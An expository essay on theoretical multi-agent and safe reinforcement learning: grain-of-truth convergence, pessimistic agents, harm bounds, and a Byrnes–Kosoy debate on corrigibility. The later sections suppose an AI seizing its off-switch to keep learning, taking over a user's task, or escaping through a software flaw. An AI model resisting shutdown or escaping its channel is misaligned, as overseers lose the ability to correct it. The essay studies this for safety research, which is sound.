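Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching, if each plays a Bayes-optimal strategy and gives positive prior probability to the others' strategies. The condition on the priors is called a grain of truth. It is hard to find a rich class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution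 to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the class contains only strategies of the form "cooperate until round $t$ or until the other defects, then defect", it includes the Bayes-optimal strategy. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, puts the Bayes-optimal strategy outside the class.

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that any program can query. The oracle correctly answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above $p$, even if that program also queries the oracle, but it may give any answer when the probability is exactly $p$. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then output the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and either answer is allowed.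 The class of all environments that programs with this oracle can generate includes environments containing other agents that reason about the same class.

A grain of truth is still not enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a round if the two coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3, although either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. Each has a prior under which departing from its own pattern very probably leads to a reward of 0 forever, so both are Bayes-optimal and neither ever tests this belief.

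Thompson sampling solves this problem. Sooner or later each agent draws an environment without the imagined punishment, and departs from its pattern. The convergence proof is short:

1. From one agent's point of view, the game and all the other agents together form a single environment. With the reflective oracle, this environment is in the agent's class.
2. By the theorem that Leike and colleagues proved for single agents in general environments, the expected gap between the best achievable value and the agent's value goes to zero.
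3. A nonnegative gap with mean $g$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $g/\varepsilon$. If the mean is 0.001, for instance, the gap exceeds 0.05 at most 2% of the time.
4. Adding these probabilities over all the agents shows that the chance of anyone being more than $\varepsilon$ from a best response goes to zero.

Leike and colleagues choose Thompson sampling because its randomness makes the agents explore enough. They don't choose it to make planning easier, since the oracle makes the Bayes-optimal policy computable too. No agent has to reason about equilibrium or even know that the other agents exist.

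*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends this work. They say that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game, Bayes-optimal players converge without Thompson sampling. For unknown games, they find that Thompson sampling is more demanding than Bayes-optimal play in that the prior's weights must sum to exactly 1. The weights of priors that favour short programs often sum to less than 1, so a draw can fail to return any environment, and the agent gets stuck. Their theorem also requires that a program can compute the prior to any chosen precision.

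The agents may converge to behavior that is good for no one. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that convergence does not imply cooperation. Agents also don't learn how others would react in situations that never arise. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and under it a permanently disabled agent counts as playing a best response, just as every action in a trap counts as optimal under the single-agent theorem. Exploration makes an agent more likely to end up disabled, and later work at the Australian National University argues that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated. Kosoy adds that traps are especially common when there are several agents, because agents remember what others have done to them.

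She also objects that every agent must use the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, so someone would in effect have to design all the agents together. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is least plausible between an AI system and a person. Even if it held in that case, a best response to someone's behaviour may not be good for that person.

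### Caution in place of sampling

Some safety proposals use the same posterior but do not sample from it. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Hutter defined a pessimistic agent that collects its most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over that set, and may defer to a mentor. Under an assumption about its models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Over time, its value also comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and it rarely defers.

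In the earlier case, an action is fatal with probability 0.05. If it otherwise yields 1 per step and a safe alternative yields 0.9, the risky action has an expected value of 0.95, so even a Bayes-optimal agent takes it. With $\beta = 0.9$, the pessimistic agent also takes it, because the favourable model alone passes the threshold. With $\beta = 0.99$, the pessimistic agent must also include the fatal model, so it chooses the safe action.

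Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 to check each action before an AI system takes it. For every hypothesis, multiply its posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, and find the hypothesis $\tilde h$ with the largest product. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $\mathrm{harm}(h)$ is the harm predicted by $h$,

$$\mathrm{harm}(h^*) \le \frac{\mu(\tilde h)}{\mu(h^*)}\,\mathrm{harm}(\tilde h).$$

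The fraction is at most 1 once the true hypothesis is at least as probable as $\tilde h$, which eventually happens with independent observations from a fixed source. The probability of harm under $\tilde h$ is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. In the example, $\tilde h$ is the fatal model, and the check rejects the risky action.

The drawback is that very unlikely hypotheses can block useful actions. If every other hypothesis predicts exactly zero harm, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion can determine the bound. Neither method explores on its own, so both need a mentor or another source of data to learn that an action that seems dangerous is safe. Kosoy's delegative agent falls between the two approaches, because it samples a policy but lets any remaining hypothesis block an action.

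### Byrnes's doubt about corrigibility

A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Kosoy's approach doesn't need a separate proof of corrigibility. If the user would lose a lot from the system seizing control of its off-switch, then seizing it would add a lot of regret, and a regret bound limits how likely that is. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thinks this looks too easy and suspects that the argument hides the hard part, though he doesn't identify a faulty step.

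His main example is Kosoy's "Hippocratic timeline-driven learning". An AI system shares a keyboard with a person who is working on a difficult task and keeps reporting how likely she is to succeed or fail over the coming hours and months. The system learns to predict what she will do and how she will later judge the results. It either lets her continue or takes over, in which case it draws, say, five courses of action from its model of her behaviour and follows the one it expects her to judge best. If her own behaviour carries at most a 1% risk of catastrophe in the next hour, the best of five draws carries at most a 5% risk. The system takes over only when the expected improvement outweighs the added risk. The method requires her to judge her short-term risks well, but she doesn't have to avoid every trap.

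Byrnes accepts that the scheme looks safe if the predictions are accurate, but he doubts that a system could make accurate predictions just by updating probabilities on a list of hypotheses. To predict where a researcher's new idea leads, the system would have to develop such ideas itself. He thinks this takes a system that pursues goals in its own thinking and is rewarded for useful new concepts. Such a system might seize its off-switch to keep learning. No regret bound holds for an algorithm that can fail in this way until someone has dealt with the failure, so the proof would have to discuss corrigibility after all.

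Kosoy replied that the Bayesian regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must vanish in the limit, relative to some natural prior. She believes this holds for deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate at which regret vanishes. As early evidence, she cited a result on what three-layer neural networks can learn from fixed data. She also said she starts with strong simplifying assumptions and relaxes them one at a time. Each of her delegative agents required less of its advisor than the one before, and the timeline scheme requires even less.

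Her reply makes it more plausible that regret bounds will apply to capable systems, but it does not answer Byrnes's concern. Because the prior and the rate are unknown, we have no number to put into the inequality for the probability of disaster. A limit also doesn't constrain what happens before the agent has learned, when seizing the off-switch once would be enough to cause disaster. And the bound covers only what the system does through its intended output channel, so it would not apply to a system that escaped through a software flaw. Kosoy has suggested running the algorithm under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data but is extremely slow.

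Experiments can't settle the disagreement yet, because the implementations still run only on toy problems. Jeon and Van Roy's test of asking about preferences had 16 arms. Researchers in universal reinforcement learning have run Thompson sampling in a small gridworld where the agent is unsure only about the location of a reward dispenser. Leike and colleagues called their equilibrium result "purely theoretical", and the 2025 version shows only that programs can approximate the strategies ever more closely, with no way to tell how close they are. Kosoy's papers on infra-Bayesian bandits, written with Appel in 2025 and with Pathak in 2026, are also theoretical. None of these proposals is known to have run on a realistic task. The large deployments of Thompson sampling are in areas such as advertising, where a bad choice loses a click.
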